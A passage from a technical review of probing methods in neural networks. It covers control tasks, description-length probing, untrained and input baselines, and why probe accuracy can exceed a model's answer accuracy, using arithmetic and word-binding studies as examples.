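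For carries, the control would give each of the 100 pairs of digits a random label. If the hidden states only stored the two digits separately, a linear probe could still predict the carry perfectly. Its selectivity would also be considerable, because a linear probe can fit almost none of the random labellings perfectly. But the probe, not the network, would be computing the carry by adding the digits. Selectivity can therefore help detect a probe that memorises, but it can't rule out a probe that does a simple calculation.

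### The control score also depends on the network

Hewitt and Liang intended the control task to measure only the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested whether it does by running the same control on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and on a copy with random weights. If only the probe mattered, the two control scores should have been about the same. But a nonlinear probe's accuracy on random tags was 69.6% with the trained model and 45.7% with the random one, and a linear probe's was 48.8% and 35.8%. Training had evidently made individual words easier to recognise, which made the random tags easier to memorise.

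Li and colleagues also trained a short input prefix that makes GPT-2 itself output the tag, without a separate classifier. This method had the lowest selectivity of the three, 19.8 points, which would suggest that it learns the most by itself. But on the random network it got only 13.1% of the real tags right, hardly better than the 12.6% for always giving the most common tag, while the two ordinary probes reached 39% and 48%. By that measure, the prefix method learns the least by itself. The two standard controls therefore give opposite results for the prefix method, although both suggest that the nonlinear probe learns more by itself than the linear one.

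Hewitt and Liang saw a similar effect between the two layers of ELMo. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second, but its selectivity was higher on the second, 31.4 compared with 26.0. They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe uses it to predict the part of speech. If so, the first layer's slightly higher accuracy would not show that it represents parts of speech better. According to the blog post, this result only reopens the question.

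Selectivity is therefore hard to interpret across checkpoints. Suppose accuracy on the real labels stays at 95% while accuracy on the control falls from 80% to 60%. Selectivity rises from 15 to 35 points, although the real quantity has become no easier to predict. The network may have stopped keeping input details that the control requires. Plotting the two accuracies separately avoids this confusion.

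Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to control tasks for another reason. The best solution to Hewitt and Liang's control is a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in the training data, so choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalise memorising, since people also have to memorise much of a language to know it. The penalty is easier to defend in a study of whether a network has learned an algorithm, because an algorithm should work on combinations that no lookup table contains.

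### Why the amount of information is the wrong measure

Their more basic argument concerns what a probe measures in the first place. Researchers often describe probing as finding out how much information about a property a network's hidden states contain. Pimentel and colleagues make this precise with mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where T is the property, R is the representation, H(T) is the uncertainty about T in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. A network computes R from its input S and, as Alain and Bengio had already noted, processing cannot add information, so

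I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

A representation cannot hold more information about a property than the input does. If every input produces a different representation, someone could in principle recover the input from its representation, so both hold the same amount of information about the property. Pimentel and colleagues consider the assumption of distinct representations mild, because two different sentences are extremely unlikely to produce exactly the same list of real numbers.

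Applied to parity, the argument is rather damaging. An integer's digits determine its parity, so the input contains one full bit of information about it when odd and even numbers are equally common. Any network that gives different integers different hidden states also contains that one bit, including a network with random weights. On this measure nothing changes at step 2,000 or at any other step, and "the network encodes parity" is true from the start. (A single position can still lack information, for instance if attention has not yet brought it the last digit.)

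Pimentel and colleagues also conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, because any probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information and a better probe gives a tighter one. This follows if the goal is to estimate mutual information, but a study of training has to measure something that changes during training. It is more useful to know whether the network has put the information in a form that its later layers can use.

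Pimentel and colleagues' experiment also shows how difficult the information is to estimate. They compared BERT, a language model, with fastText, which gives every word a fixed vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT's vectors must contain at least as much information about parts of speech, because each vector identifies its word. By their estimates, however, BERT was ahead in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it was 4.2% behind. BERT can't contain less information, so the probes must have failed to extract some of it from limited data. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers rigorously define how easy information is to extract, though they don't offer a definition.

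### Measuring how hard the probe has to work

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure something close to this. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe assigns probability q to the correct label, an efficient code can send that label in −log₂ q bits, so a confident, correct probe makes the message short. But Bob also needs the probe, so a complete measure has to count the bits for the probe as well as those for the labels.

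Their online code avoids sending the probe directly. Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe and a training method, and she sends the labels in blocks. After each block, both of them train the same probe on all the labels sent so far, and she uses it to encode the next block. The total length is

L = t_1 log₂ K − Σ_(i=1)^(S−1) log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_(i+1))

Here K is the number of classes, the S blocks end at examples t_1, t_2, ..., t_S, and p_i is the probability that a probe trained on the first t_i examples gives to the labels in the next block. No probe has been trained before the first block, so each of its labels takes log₂ K bits to encode. Voita and Titov's first block held 0.1% of the data, and the later blocks ended at 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.8%, roughly doubling each time up to 100%.

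Suppose there are 160 labels to encode, from two classes. The first 10 take 10 bits, and after seeing them the probe gives every correct label a probability of 0.9. Each remaining label then takes about 0.15 bits, for a total of about 33 bits. With another representation, the probe might stay at chance until it has seen 80 labels and only then reach 0.9, for a total of about 92 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the second needs eight times as many examples.

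Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo, using a nonlinear probe with two hidden layers and the same real and random tags as Hewitt and Liang.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbits | 302 kbits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbits | 515 kbits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbits | 717 kbits |

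At layer 0, where a word's vector does not yet depend on its context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags. This makes sense, because a random tag depends only on the word, while the real tag of a word like "love" depends on the sentence. The code for the random tags was still much longer, since the probe had to learn them word by word. When Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe sizes, accuracy at layer 0 was higher on the random tags in eight of the ten cases, but the code was always shorter for the real ones.

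Code length also separated trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy did. On a related part-of-speech task, a probe reached 97.8% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% when the layers above the word vectors had random weights. The code for the random version was about 50% longer, at 294 kbits compared with 192.

Code length could help in studying the delay between probe scores and outputs. Once a parity probe reaches 99.7%, its accuracy can barely improve, but the code can keep getting shorter as the probe needs fewer examples to learn parity. If code length kept falling after step 2,000, that would suggest the network was still reorganising its representation of parity. If it stayed flat, that would fit better with an encoder that had already learned to represent parity, though not necessarily carries.

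Code length still depends on the type of probe, its training method and the dataset. A representation that is easy for a probe to learn from may not be easy for the network's later layers to use, though there is some evidence that short code lengths go with use by the network. Belinkov's survey mentions that Lovering and colleagues found networks tend to make predictions consistent with a property when its code is short.

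### Properties that the task does not need

Even if a probe passes all of these controls and the network does hold the property in an accessible form, the property may be irrelevant to the network's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training networks on data in which a property could not help with the task.

Their networks read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. In one version of the training data, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help the networks choose an answer. For comparison, they trained other networks on an equally large sample of ordinary sentence pairs. They then probed both kinds of network for tense, using new sentences in the past and present, on which guessing would be 50% accurate.

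The probe scored 82.8% on a typical network of the first kind and 82.9% on its counterpart. Results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar. The probe could not have succeeded by memorising verbs, because the test sentences used verbs not in its training set.

Most of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which were pretrained on a large amount of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the two scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still well above 50% and still almost the same whether or not tense could have helped.

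In a second experiment, Ravichander and colleagues used strings of the letters a and b instead of language. The networks read two strings and decided whether they began with the same letter. The researchers also inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, but its presence had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect whether a string contained a c with accuracy considerably above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this irrelevant information, and a larger probe did not reliably find more of it.

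Ravichander and colleagues describe the networks as learning to encode such properties incidentally. The results fit equally well with networks that had kept information already present in their input, and a comparison with an untrained network would help decide between the two explanations. The probe also had a hidden layer of 200 units, so a linear probe might have found less. Either way, the experiments undermine the common inference that if a property is decodable and would be useful for a task, the network represents it because of the task.

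Parity is certainly useful to the Collatz network, but a probe might have decoded it just as early if it were not. To check, one could probe the same checkpoints for a property that the Collatz step never uses, preferably one about as hard to compute from the digits. If probe accuracy rose at the same time for both properties, the early parity score would be weak evidence of the network's progress on its task. If it rose first for parity, training on the task would be the more likely cause. Interventions can then test whether the network uses the information the probe decodes.

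### What a probe study should report

Belinkov advises researchers to define the network's task and the probe's task separately, report lower and upper bounds for the probe's score, and choose controls that suit their question. Five controls matter most for claims about when a quantity becomes decodable.

The first check is to vary the size of the training set and the size of the probe. Fitting the probe on, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples shows whether it learns a simple pattern from few examples or needs nearly every case. Hewitt and Liang found that cutting their training data from about 40,000 sentences to 4,000 and 400 made part-of-speech probes more selective. If a probe is accurate only with a large hidden layer, the probe itself may be computing the quantity.

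The penalty on the weights needs a similar sweep, particularly when there are fewer training examples than the width plus one. Researchers usually set it so that training and test accuracy are close, but Hewitt and Liang found that this is not enough to make a probe selective. A result that holds at only one value of the penalty is fragile. A study of training should also use the same settings at every checkpoint, because otherwise a rise in the curve may come from a change in the probe.

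Shuffled labels are a common control, but researchers use the term for two different procedures. Shuffling the labels across individual examples destroys any pattern, so if inputs do not repeat, test accuracy will be close to chance however powerful the probe is. This is a good check for errors such as test examples that leaked into the training set. It reveals little about the probe's capacity, and "selectivity" measured this way is little more than accuracy minus chance. This limitation probably applies to the study by Sesodia and colleagues, in which each prompt listed the links of a cycle in random order. Hewitt and Liang's design gives every occurrence of a word or digit the same random label. It is the more demanding control because the probe can memorise those labels.

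If all the prompts share a few sentence patterns, a probe can also take a shortcut by learning features of those patterns, and still do well on new prompts of the same kind. Researchers can guard against this by testing the probe on sentence patterns, numbers or combinations held out of the training set, as Kudo and colleagues did with the equations in their puzzles.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, describe a problem with a probe that an ordinary test set can miss. They studied a model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction, and a linear probe predicted how much of the task remained with an R² of 0.95. They then changed the object in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, while the images still showed the robot moving the pear. The prediction hardly changed, so the probe had probably relied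 on the images alone. A new probe at a later layer, trained partly on such mismatched instructions, responded to them, but its R² on ordinary inputs was only 0.33. The drop is partly due to the change of layer and to the rough labels that the researchers had to use for the mismatched cases.

Finally, researchers should choose the layer without looking at the test data. Suppose that probes at all 24 layers of a network can only guess. With 40 test examples and independent errors, the best of the 24 scores would average about 65%, rather than 50%. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real increase would be smaller. Researchers can avoid it by using a separate validation set to choose the layer, position and penalty, and then running the test once. Kudo and colleagues also took the best layer, but their test set was large enough that the problem nearly disappears.

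This mistake is particularly harmful in studies of early decodability because it doesn't affect all checkpoints equally. Picking the best layer can add many points early in training, when most layers score near chance, but almost nothing late in training, when most score near 100%. A curve of the best layer's score at each checkpoint therefore tends to rise too early, which makes the gap between the probe and the network's output look longer than it is.

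## Did the network compute the quantity or carry it over from the input?

A probe can pass every test of its capacity and still give a false impression of what the network computed. If the input already contains the quantity in an easily readable form, the hidden states may contain it too, because the network has not discarded it. Even a weak probe that learns from few examples will then succeed. High selectivity does not rule out that the quantity was carried over from the input. Parity in the Collatz study is one such quantity.

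### What the base-8 probes need

Number the base-8 digits of an integer n from the right, starting with d_0. Then

n = d_0 + 8·d_1 + 64·d_2 + …

Every term after the first is a multiple of 8, so n and d_0 leave the same remainder when divided by 2, 4 or 8. The remainder modulo 16 also depends on whether d_1 is odd, because 8·d_1 is a multiple of 16 only when d_1 is even. For example, 93 is 135 in base 8. Its last digit, 5, gives the remainders 1, 1 and 5 modulo 2, 4 and 8. The digit before it, 3, is odd, so the remainder modulo 16 is 5 + 8 = 13.

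Gomezjurado fitted one probe to each of the last four binary digits of n. The last base-8 digit of n determines the last three binary digits, and the parity of the base-8 digit before it determines the fourth from the end. None of the four requires arithmetic, since each can be looked up in a table with eight entries.

The probes need information about which digit came last, because Gomezjurado averaged the encoder's states over all positions. If the encoder only passed on a vector for each digit with a vector for its position added, the average would show which digits occur in n but not their order, so 135, 153 and 531 would have the same average. A probe could then do no better than predict the parity that is more common among the digits. For four or five random digits, the length of almost all integers up to 10,000 in base 8, that prediction is right 11 times in 16, or about 69% of the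 time.

The parity probe scored 99.7%, so the encoder must distinguish the last digit from the others, perhaps by copying it to other positions. This structure is real and the task needs it, but it concerns the order of the digits and involves no calculation.

The other scores fit this explanation well. The probes for the second and third binary digits were above 99% from step 2,000. The probe for the fourth started at 67.6%, close to what unordered digits would give, and reached about 96% near step 130,000. Gomezjurado concludes that the encoder resolves remainders from coarse to fine, but the encoder may have marked the last digit early and the digit before it much later. Networks trained in other bases could distinguish the two explanations. In base 16, one digit determines all four binary digits, so under the digit explanation the fourth should become decodable as early as the rest. In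 base 4, even the third should become decodable late.

The version of the study that gives these scores does not report probe scores for an untrained encoder or for shuffled labels. The slow rise in the fourth probe's score is still good evidence that the encoder changed, but there is no such evidence for the early parity score.

### Fitting the probe to the input

The most direct check is to fit the same kind of probe to the input. If the input is an integer, it could be represented as a list of zeros and ones that marks the digit at each position. For a language model, the probe's input could be the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. If the probe does as well on the input as on the hidden states, its score is no evidence that the network has computed anything.

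For sentences, it is hard to decide what a probe should receive as input, because a word's hidden state also contains information about the surrounding words. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, measured how much of this information remains. They gave a small nonlinear probe the state of a single word in BERT and had it predict a neighbouring word from a vocabulary of 8,282. It predicted the next word correctly 62.3% of the time at layer 3 and the previous word 51.2% of the time at layer 2. With context-independent embeddings, its accuracy was at most 12%.

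A probe for grammar could learn grammar from its own training data, using only the identities of nearby words. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis, and they argue that the usual baselines cannot rule it out. Random word vectors and random labels test only whether the probe can memorise, and word embeddings contain no context. An untrained network does mix in some context, but a trained one might do better only because it encodes the same words in a form that is easier for the probe to use.

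They also found that the amount of training data can determine whether a probe does better on embeddings or on a hidden layer. A probe that named the grammatical relation between two words did better on BERT's embeddings than on layer 6 until it had more than about 1,000 training examples. Width also mattered. ELMo's embeddings are half as wide as its first layer, and repeating each embedding to match that width put the embeddings ahead for up to about 2,000 examples, even though the repetition adds no information. With all the training data, the doubled embeddings reached 73%, compared with 86% for the first layer. A fair input baseline should therefore match the width of the hidden state, and researchers should report it for several training set sizes.

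In arithmetic, the counterpart of the context-only hypothesis is that the hidden state contains only the input digits. This is easier to test because the researcher knows the digits exactly. The digits together determine every step of the algorithm, so the relevant baseline is the best score a linear probe can get from the digits.

### Untrained networks and the checkpoint at step 0

An input baseline doesn't account for what the architecture does without training. A network with random weights still moves information between positions and combines it nonlinearly, which makes some quantities easier to decode.

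Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, measured this effect in LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time. They probed for parts of speech and for supertags, a set of 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. When the probes were trained on all the labelled data, an untrained LSTM was only 3 points behind the best trained one on parts of speech and 8 points behind on supertags. With 1% of the data, the untrained LSTM did worse than every trained network and worse than simply giving each word its most common tag.

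The probes had a hidden layer of 1,000 units, so with enough examples they could memorise which tags go with which combinations of words. Zhang and Bowman checked this by probing for neighbouring words, and the untrained LSTM did better than any trained one. The trained networks thus kept less exact information about neighbouring words but gave better tags, which suggests that they learned something about grammar. Kunz and Kuhlmann would reply that the trained networks may have kept a more useful selection of the context. Either way, training made the tags easier to read, but tests with only the full data would have shown little sign of it.

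*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison with untrained networks into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the large number of regions tested. According to the paper, claiming that a network computes a quantity because a probe can decode it is a different kind of error. The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another, and a larger sample does not fix that.

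The proposed test fits the same probe to B networks that cannot contain the mechanism in question, for example because their weights are random. Then

p = (1 + number of these networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual 5% threshold. With 100, the trained network's result is not significant at that threshold if five or more random networks match it.

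The paper applies the test with 100 random networks to three probes. The first predicted whether a film review was positive from BERT's hidden states, averaged over each text. It did far better than guessing at every layer, but trained BERT was not distinguishable from the random versions at any layer. An average of random word vectors still reflects roughly which words occur, and a few words such as "awful" probably provide most of the information a classifier needs. The second probe, for parts of speech, did better on trained BERT than on the random networks only in the middle layers.

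The third predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M, a small language model. The random networks kept the trained embeddings, and only the later layers had random weights. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 by the last random layer. The trained model clearly outperformed the random ones in its final layers, so those layers contributed something. But comparing the trained model only with random guessing would have overstated their contribution, because the embeddings already contained geographic information.

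Randomising the whole network tests whether training contributed at all, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest tests whether training the later layers contributed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the increase over the random networks. For a study of training, that increase matters more than the p-value.

A study also needs the input baseline, because a probe can do better on a trained network than on an untrained one even if the trained network didn't calculate the quantity. For example, a parity probe would probably do better on the trained Collatz encoder, since training rewards the encoder for marking the last digit. That result would show that training had made parity easier to read, but not that the encoder had calculated anything.

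In a study of training, the most natural untrained network is the step 0 checkpoint, which has the weights the run started from, so a probe curve should begin there. Gomezjurado's text gives no parity score from before step 2,000, so a reader cannot tell whether accuracy climbed steeply during those steps or was high from the start. A high start is possible, because similar probes did well on a small Pythia model with random weights. Since step 0 is only one random initialisation, fitting the probe to several would show how much the score varies by chance.

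### Networks that keep their input

A network may also do its task well without computing the quantity that a probe finds in it. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, investigated this for posteriors, which give the probability of each possible value of something unseen, given noisy evidence about it. Orhan and Ma (2017) had argued that networks learn to represent posteriors even when their training rewards only good estimates.

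Kalburge and Lengyel trained networks on similar tasks. In cue combination, two groups of 50 simulated neurons respond to the same stimulus, and the network estimates the stimulus from their activity. In coordinate transformation, each group responds to its own stimulus, and the network estimates the sum of the two stimuli. The input always contains everything needed to calculate the posterior, so a powerful probe could decode the posterior even from a copy of the input. Kalburge and Lengyel use the term "readout fallacy" for the mistake of concluding from such a success that the network computed the posterior.

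They therefore added a second probe to reconstruct the input from the hidden layer. If a network had replaced its input with a posterior, this probe should do badly, because many inputs lead to the same posterior. For comparison, they also built a "copycat" network whose hidden layer copies the input and an ideal network whose hidden layer encodes only the posterior.

The posterior was decodable from the trained networks, but in most conditions the input was too, about as well as from the copycat. *Distinguishing probabilistic from non-probabilistic neural representations*, an earlier version of the work covering only these two tasks, describes the networks' computation as "akin to input re-representation".

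In cue combination, even a linear probe can get the posterior from the copycat. Let x_i be the number of times neuron i fires and f_i(z) its typical response to a stimulus z. If the neurons' total response is about the same for every stimulus, then

log p(z | x) = Σ x_i log f_i(z) + constant

so the log-posterior is just a weighted sum of the inputs.

Coordinate transformation is a better test because a linear probe does worse on the copycat than on the ideal network in this task. The probe's performance on the trained networks fell between the two. But when Kalburge and Lengyel compared linear with nonlinear probes, the gap did not differ significantly between trained and untrained networks. So there is no clear sign that training put the posterior into a more readable form.

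In their third task, recurrent networks with 13 hidden units learned to accurately track a changing value through 40 noisy measurements, yet the posterior became less decodable as training went on. A researcher who used the posterior probe to measure progress would have concluded that these networks were getting worse.

Requiring the input to disappear would be too strict for a transformer, because the residual stream carries the input forward by design. A network can compute the carry in 47 + 38 and still leave the 7 and the 8 readable. Kalburge and Lengyel also offer a weaker criterion that lets the network keep other information as long as a simple linear readout can isolate the quantity. One could apply it to arithmetic by comparing a linear probe on the network's hidden states with the same probe on a copycat.

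### Position and wording

A probe can also succeed by reading something that only correlates with its target, and position is a common example. In a string of balanced brackets, the depth is always 1 after the first character and 0 after the last. A probe that reads only the position will therefore predict depth better than a constant guess.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested for this problem. They copied hidden states from a run in which a language model wrote out its reasoning, one at a time, into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labeled each state by whether the second run then gave the right answer. Across 25 tasks, linear probes predicted these labels with an average AUROC of 0.836 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.796 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

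Earlier work had found that states from early in the reasoning succeed more often. A probe might therefore score well by estimating a state's position in the reasoning. As a control, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks any other link between state and label. Probes fitted to the shuffled labels averaged only 0.552 and 0.532. In a second control, they gave every state at a given position the same random label, and the probes averaged 0.615 and 0.599.

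For most tasks, then, position explains little of the probes' success. Multistep arithmetic in Llama is an exception, since probes there reach an AUROC of about 0.70 on the shuffled labels, compared with 0.88 on the real ones.

Shuffling labels within positions still leaves question difficulty as a confound, because it mixes labels from different questions. States from easier questions lead to the right answer more often, so a probe that recognised easy questions would beat the shuffled control without detecting any difference between the states of a single question. Scoring the probe separately within each question would rule this out.

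The wording of prompts can have an even larger effect. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines attempts to detect whether a language model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers subtract the model's average activations on ordinary prompts from its average on prompts that announce a test, then score how well the resulting direction separates new examples. Some have asked whether this score rises with model size.

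Noël wrote six framings that announce a test and six ordinary ones, and combined them into 36 pairs around identical task text. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, depending on the pair. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores.

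Format alone also largely separated the examples used for scoring, because the "test" examples were synthetic multiple-choice questions and the others were real user requests. Even a direction with no information about testing recovered a substantial part of the published scores.

Comparing checkpoints of one model carries the same risk as comparing models of different sizes. If the network's response to a particular wording changes during training, the probe curve can rise for reasons unrelated to the target. Plotting the curve for several wordings would reveal this.

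### Targets that the input does not give away

Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by choosing a target that a linear probe cannot read from the input. For example, Sesodia and colleagues probed for intermediate nodes, and finding one requires following the links in the prompt. Problems arise when the prompt states a related value. In tasks where objects move between boxes, for instance, probes can read an object's first placement better than its current one.

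Carries seem to be a natural choice for the Collatz step, but they are easier to read from the input than one might expect. The carry into column k of 3n + 1 is at least t when

3 · (n mod 8^k) + 1 ≥ t · 8^k

and n mod 8^k is a weighted sum of the last k digits. A linear probe that can read each digit separately could therefore calculate any carry, given precise enough weights. Even one digit goes a long way. When n is odd, d_1 by itself determines the carry out of its column unless it is 2 or 5. Guessing the likelier carry in those two cases gives the right answer for about 91% of odd integers.

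The parity of the second-to-last base-8 digit of 3n + 1 is a better target. That digit is odd when exactly one of d_1 (the second-to-last digit of n) and the incoming carry is odd. For odd n, the carry is 0, 1, 2 or 2 when the last digit of n is 1, 3, 5 or 7, so the carry is odd only when the last digit is 3. No linear probe can fit the parity of two bits, so a probe on the input must get at least one of the four combinations of odd and even wrong. The rarest combinations each make up an eighth of the cases, so the probe's accuracy cannot exceed 87.5%.

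If a linear probe on the encoder's states scored 99% on this target at step 2,000 but not at step 0, training would have taught the encoder to combine two digits in a way that a linear probe alone cannot.

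## Does the output lack what the probe finds?

Even if a probe passes all of these tests and finds the right value on inputs that the network answers wrongly, the output may still contain that information, because the answer is only a summary of the output. The network gives a score to every possible token, but the evaluation keeps only the top-scoring one, compares it with the right one, and often requires several tokens in a row to be correct. Each of these steps can hide information that is present in the output.

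### Gaps that come from scoring

Exact match counts an answer as correct only if every digit is right. If a network gets each of five digits right 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). A probe for one of those digits might also score 80%, and comparing that with 33% would suggest a large gap between probe and output, even though the output gets that digit right equally often. Exact match also exaggerates late progress. As per-digit accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and 99%, exact match rises from 33% to 59%, 77% and 95%.

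Real mistakes are rarely independent. With 80% accuracy per digit, exact match can range from zero, if every answer has one wrong digit, to 80%, if the mistakes all fall in the same answers. In the Collatz study, answers have up to five digits in base 8, and the 38% exact match at step 2,000 would imply about 82% accuracy per digit if mistakes were independent. That is still below the parity probe's 99.7%, but much closer than 38%.

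Measured accuracy also depends on the format of the answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-8B 1,200 yes-or-no questions, and 113 of its responses contained neither "yes" nor "no". The model got 93.7% of the other questions right, but only 84.8% of all 1,200 when those 113 responses counted as wrong.

A cut-off can also turn a smooth improvement into a jump. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, worked this out for a linear model that learns to reproduce the outputs of another linear model. A prediction counts as correct if its squared error is below a cut-off ε. If the mean squared error is L, then with many examples

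accuracy = erf(√(ε / 2L))

where erf, the error function, gives the share of normally distributed errors that fall within the cut-off. Late in training, L falls roughly exponentially, so every tenfold drop takes about the same time. As L goes from 100ε to 10ε, ε and 0.1ε, accuracy goes from 8% to 25%, 68% and 99.8%. Most of the gain comes in the last two intervals, although learning has not sped up.

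This model also groks. Late in training, its error on new examples is 1/(1 − √λ)² times its training error, where λ is the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. For λ = 0.9 the factor is about 380, so the error on new examples crosses the cut-off much later than the training error does. Levi and colleagues write that "nothing particularly interesting is happening at this threshold". Their result doesn't cover networks whose hidden states reorganise during the delay, and accuracy is not usually an exact function of the loss. But picking the top-scoring token also involves a cut-off. The right token's score can rise for a long time before it becomes the highest, much as log-probability can rise before accuracy in algorithmic tasks.

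### Hidden state, scores and answer

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, separate the steps between hidden state and answer. Let Z be the right answer, R the final hidden state, S the scores of the candidate answers and Ẑ the candidate with the highest score. The network computes S from R and picks Ẑ from S, and neither step can add information, so

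H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

An ideal observer who sees the hidden state can predict the right answer at least as well as one who sees only the scores, who in turn can predict it at least as well as one who sees only the network's answer. The information missing from the scores is H(Z | S) − H(Z | R). Comparing a probe with the network's answer cannot measure this difference, because that comparison also includes the information lost by choosing a single candidate.

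Their counterexample has two classes. The label Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, R equals Z, and the scores of the two classes are 0 and Z − 2. The scores are then 0 and −2 when Z is 0, and 0 and −1 when Z is 1. Class 0 has the higher score in both cases, so the network is wrong whenever Z is 1, while a probe on R gets all of these cases right. Yet the second score still determines Z exactly, and adding 1.5 to it would make every answer correct. The label is lost only when the network picks the class with the higher score.

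The inequality applies only to the final hidden state. Many probes read a middle layer, and later layers also bring in information from other positions, so the final state can contain more or less information about the answer than the middle one did.

### A model that always says yes

Villuri and colleagues found something close to the counterexample in a real language model. They gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were invalid, each because of a single change in meaning. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A linear probe at layer 18 separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 on types of argument it had not been fitted on.

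Without any fitting, the difference between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.887. The model always answered "YES" because this difference was positive in every trial, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues raised accuracy to 81% by subtracting a constant fitted on other types of argument. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect and brought the average difference almost exactly to zero.

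The probe's AUROC was still 0.076 higher than that of the score difference, but only 0.010 and 0.008 higher in the 4B and 8B models. The remaining gap may not reflect information missing from the output, since the probe was trained on labelled examples and the score difference was a fixed calculation. The probe also relied partly on plausibility. It still reached an AUROC of 0.817 without the premises, perhaps because many of the false conclusions sounded odd by themselves.

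The two measurements can help diagnose a model whose answers are useless. If the score difference ranks the examples well, the cut-off is in the wrong place and adding a constant can correct it. If only the probe ranks them well, the score difference lacks information that the probe detects. On a task about an ant that moves around a grid, the small model again always answered yes. For paths of two or three moves, the probe reached 0.704 and the score difference 0.587. This is the study's clearest sign of information that is missing from the two answer scores. For four to six moves, both were below 0.6, so there was little information for either to detect.

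One result doesn't fit this scheme well. When the 4B model had to reply with arbitrary letters instead of "YES" and "NO", its score difference had an AUROC of 0.03 in one arrangement, which means the ranking was almost perfectly reversed. Adding a constant would not fix that, but swapping the two letters would, because the scores contained the answer here too.

### A binding task followed through training

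Ravulapalli and Chadha studied a task in which a model has to recall which words were paired in its prompt. The prompt lists several pairs, such as "driver: wait", adds some distracting tokens, and ends with "The task for driver is:". The pairs are new in every trial, so the model can't have learned them in training.

In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) had already tested 16 trained models on this task with eight pairs. On trials that the models got wrong, a linear probe was right 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight tasks in the prompt. When the researchers changed only the name in the question, the probe's prediction tended to change accordingly, so it was not just reading the most recent pair.

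Ravulapalli and Chadha then used public Pythia checkpoints to study how this gap develops. Probe accuracy rose over pretraining in the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, but ended at or below chance in the 160 and 410 million parameter models. Recorded results for OLMo-2 suggest a similar rise, but the code that produced them is missing. The table shows how Pythia-1.4B's errors changed, with six pairs in the prompt and 400 trials at each checkpoint. The last column counts cases where the probe was right and the model gave the right task a probability of at least one in six.

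| Training step | Wrong answers | Probe right | Probe right, model's probability at least 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 330 | 75 | 11 |
| 8,000 | 321 | 74 | 10 |
| 32,000 | 306 | 156 | 22 |
| 143,000 | 272 | 225 | 78 |

By the end of training, the probe was right on 83% of the model's errors. In about a third of those cases, the model also gave the right task a competitive score. In the other 147, it looks more like the information never reached the output, but a low score for the right task does not establish that, because a decoder might still recover the answer from the pattern of all the scores.

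A second implementation, which shares no analysis code with the first, compared probe accuracy with the model's own accuracy at every public checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B. Probe accuracy rose from 26.1% to 97.2%, while the model's own accuracy reached only 61.0%. The gap grew by 17.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training steps.

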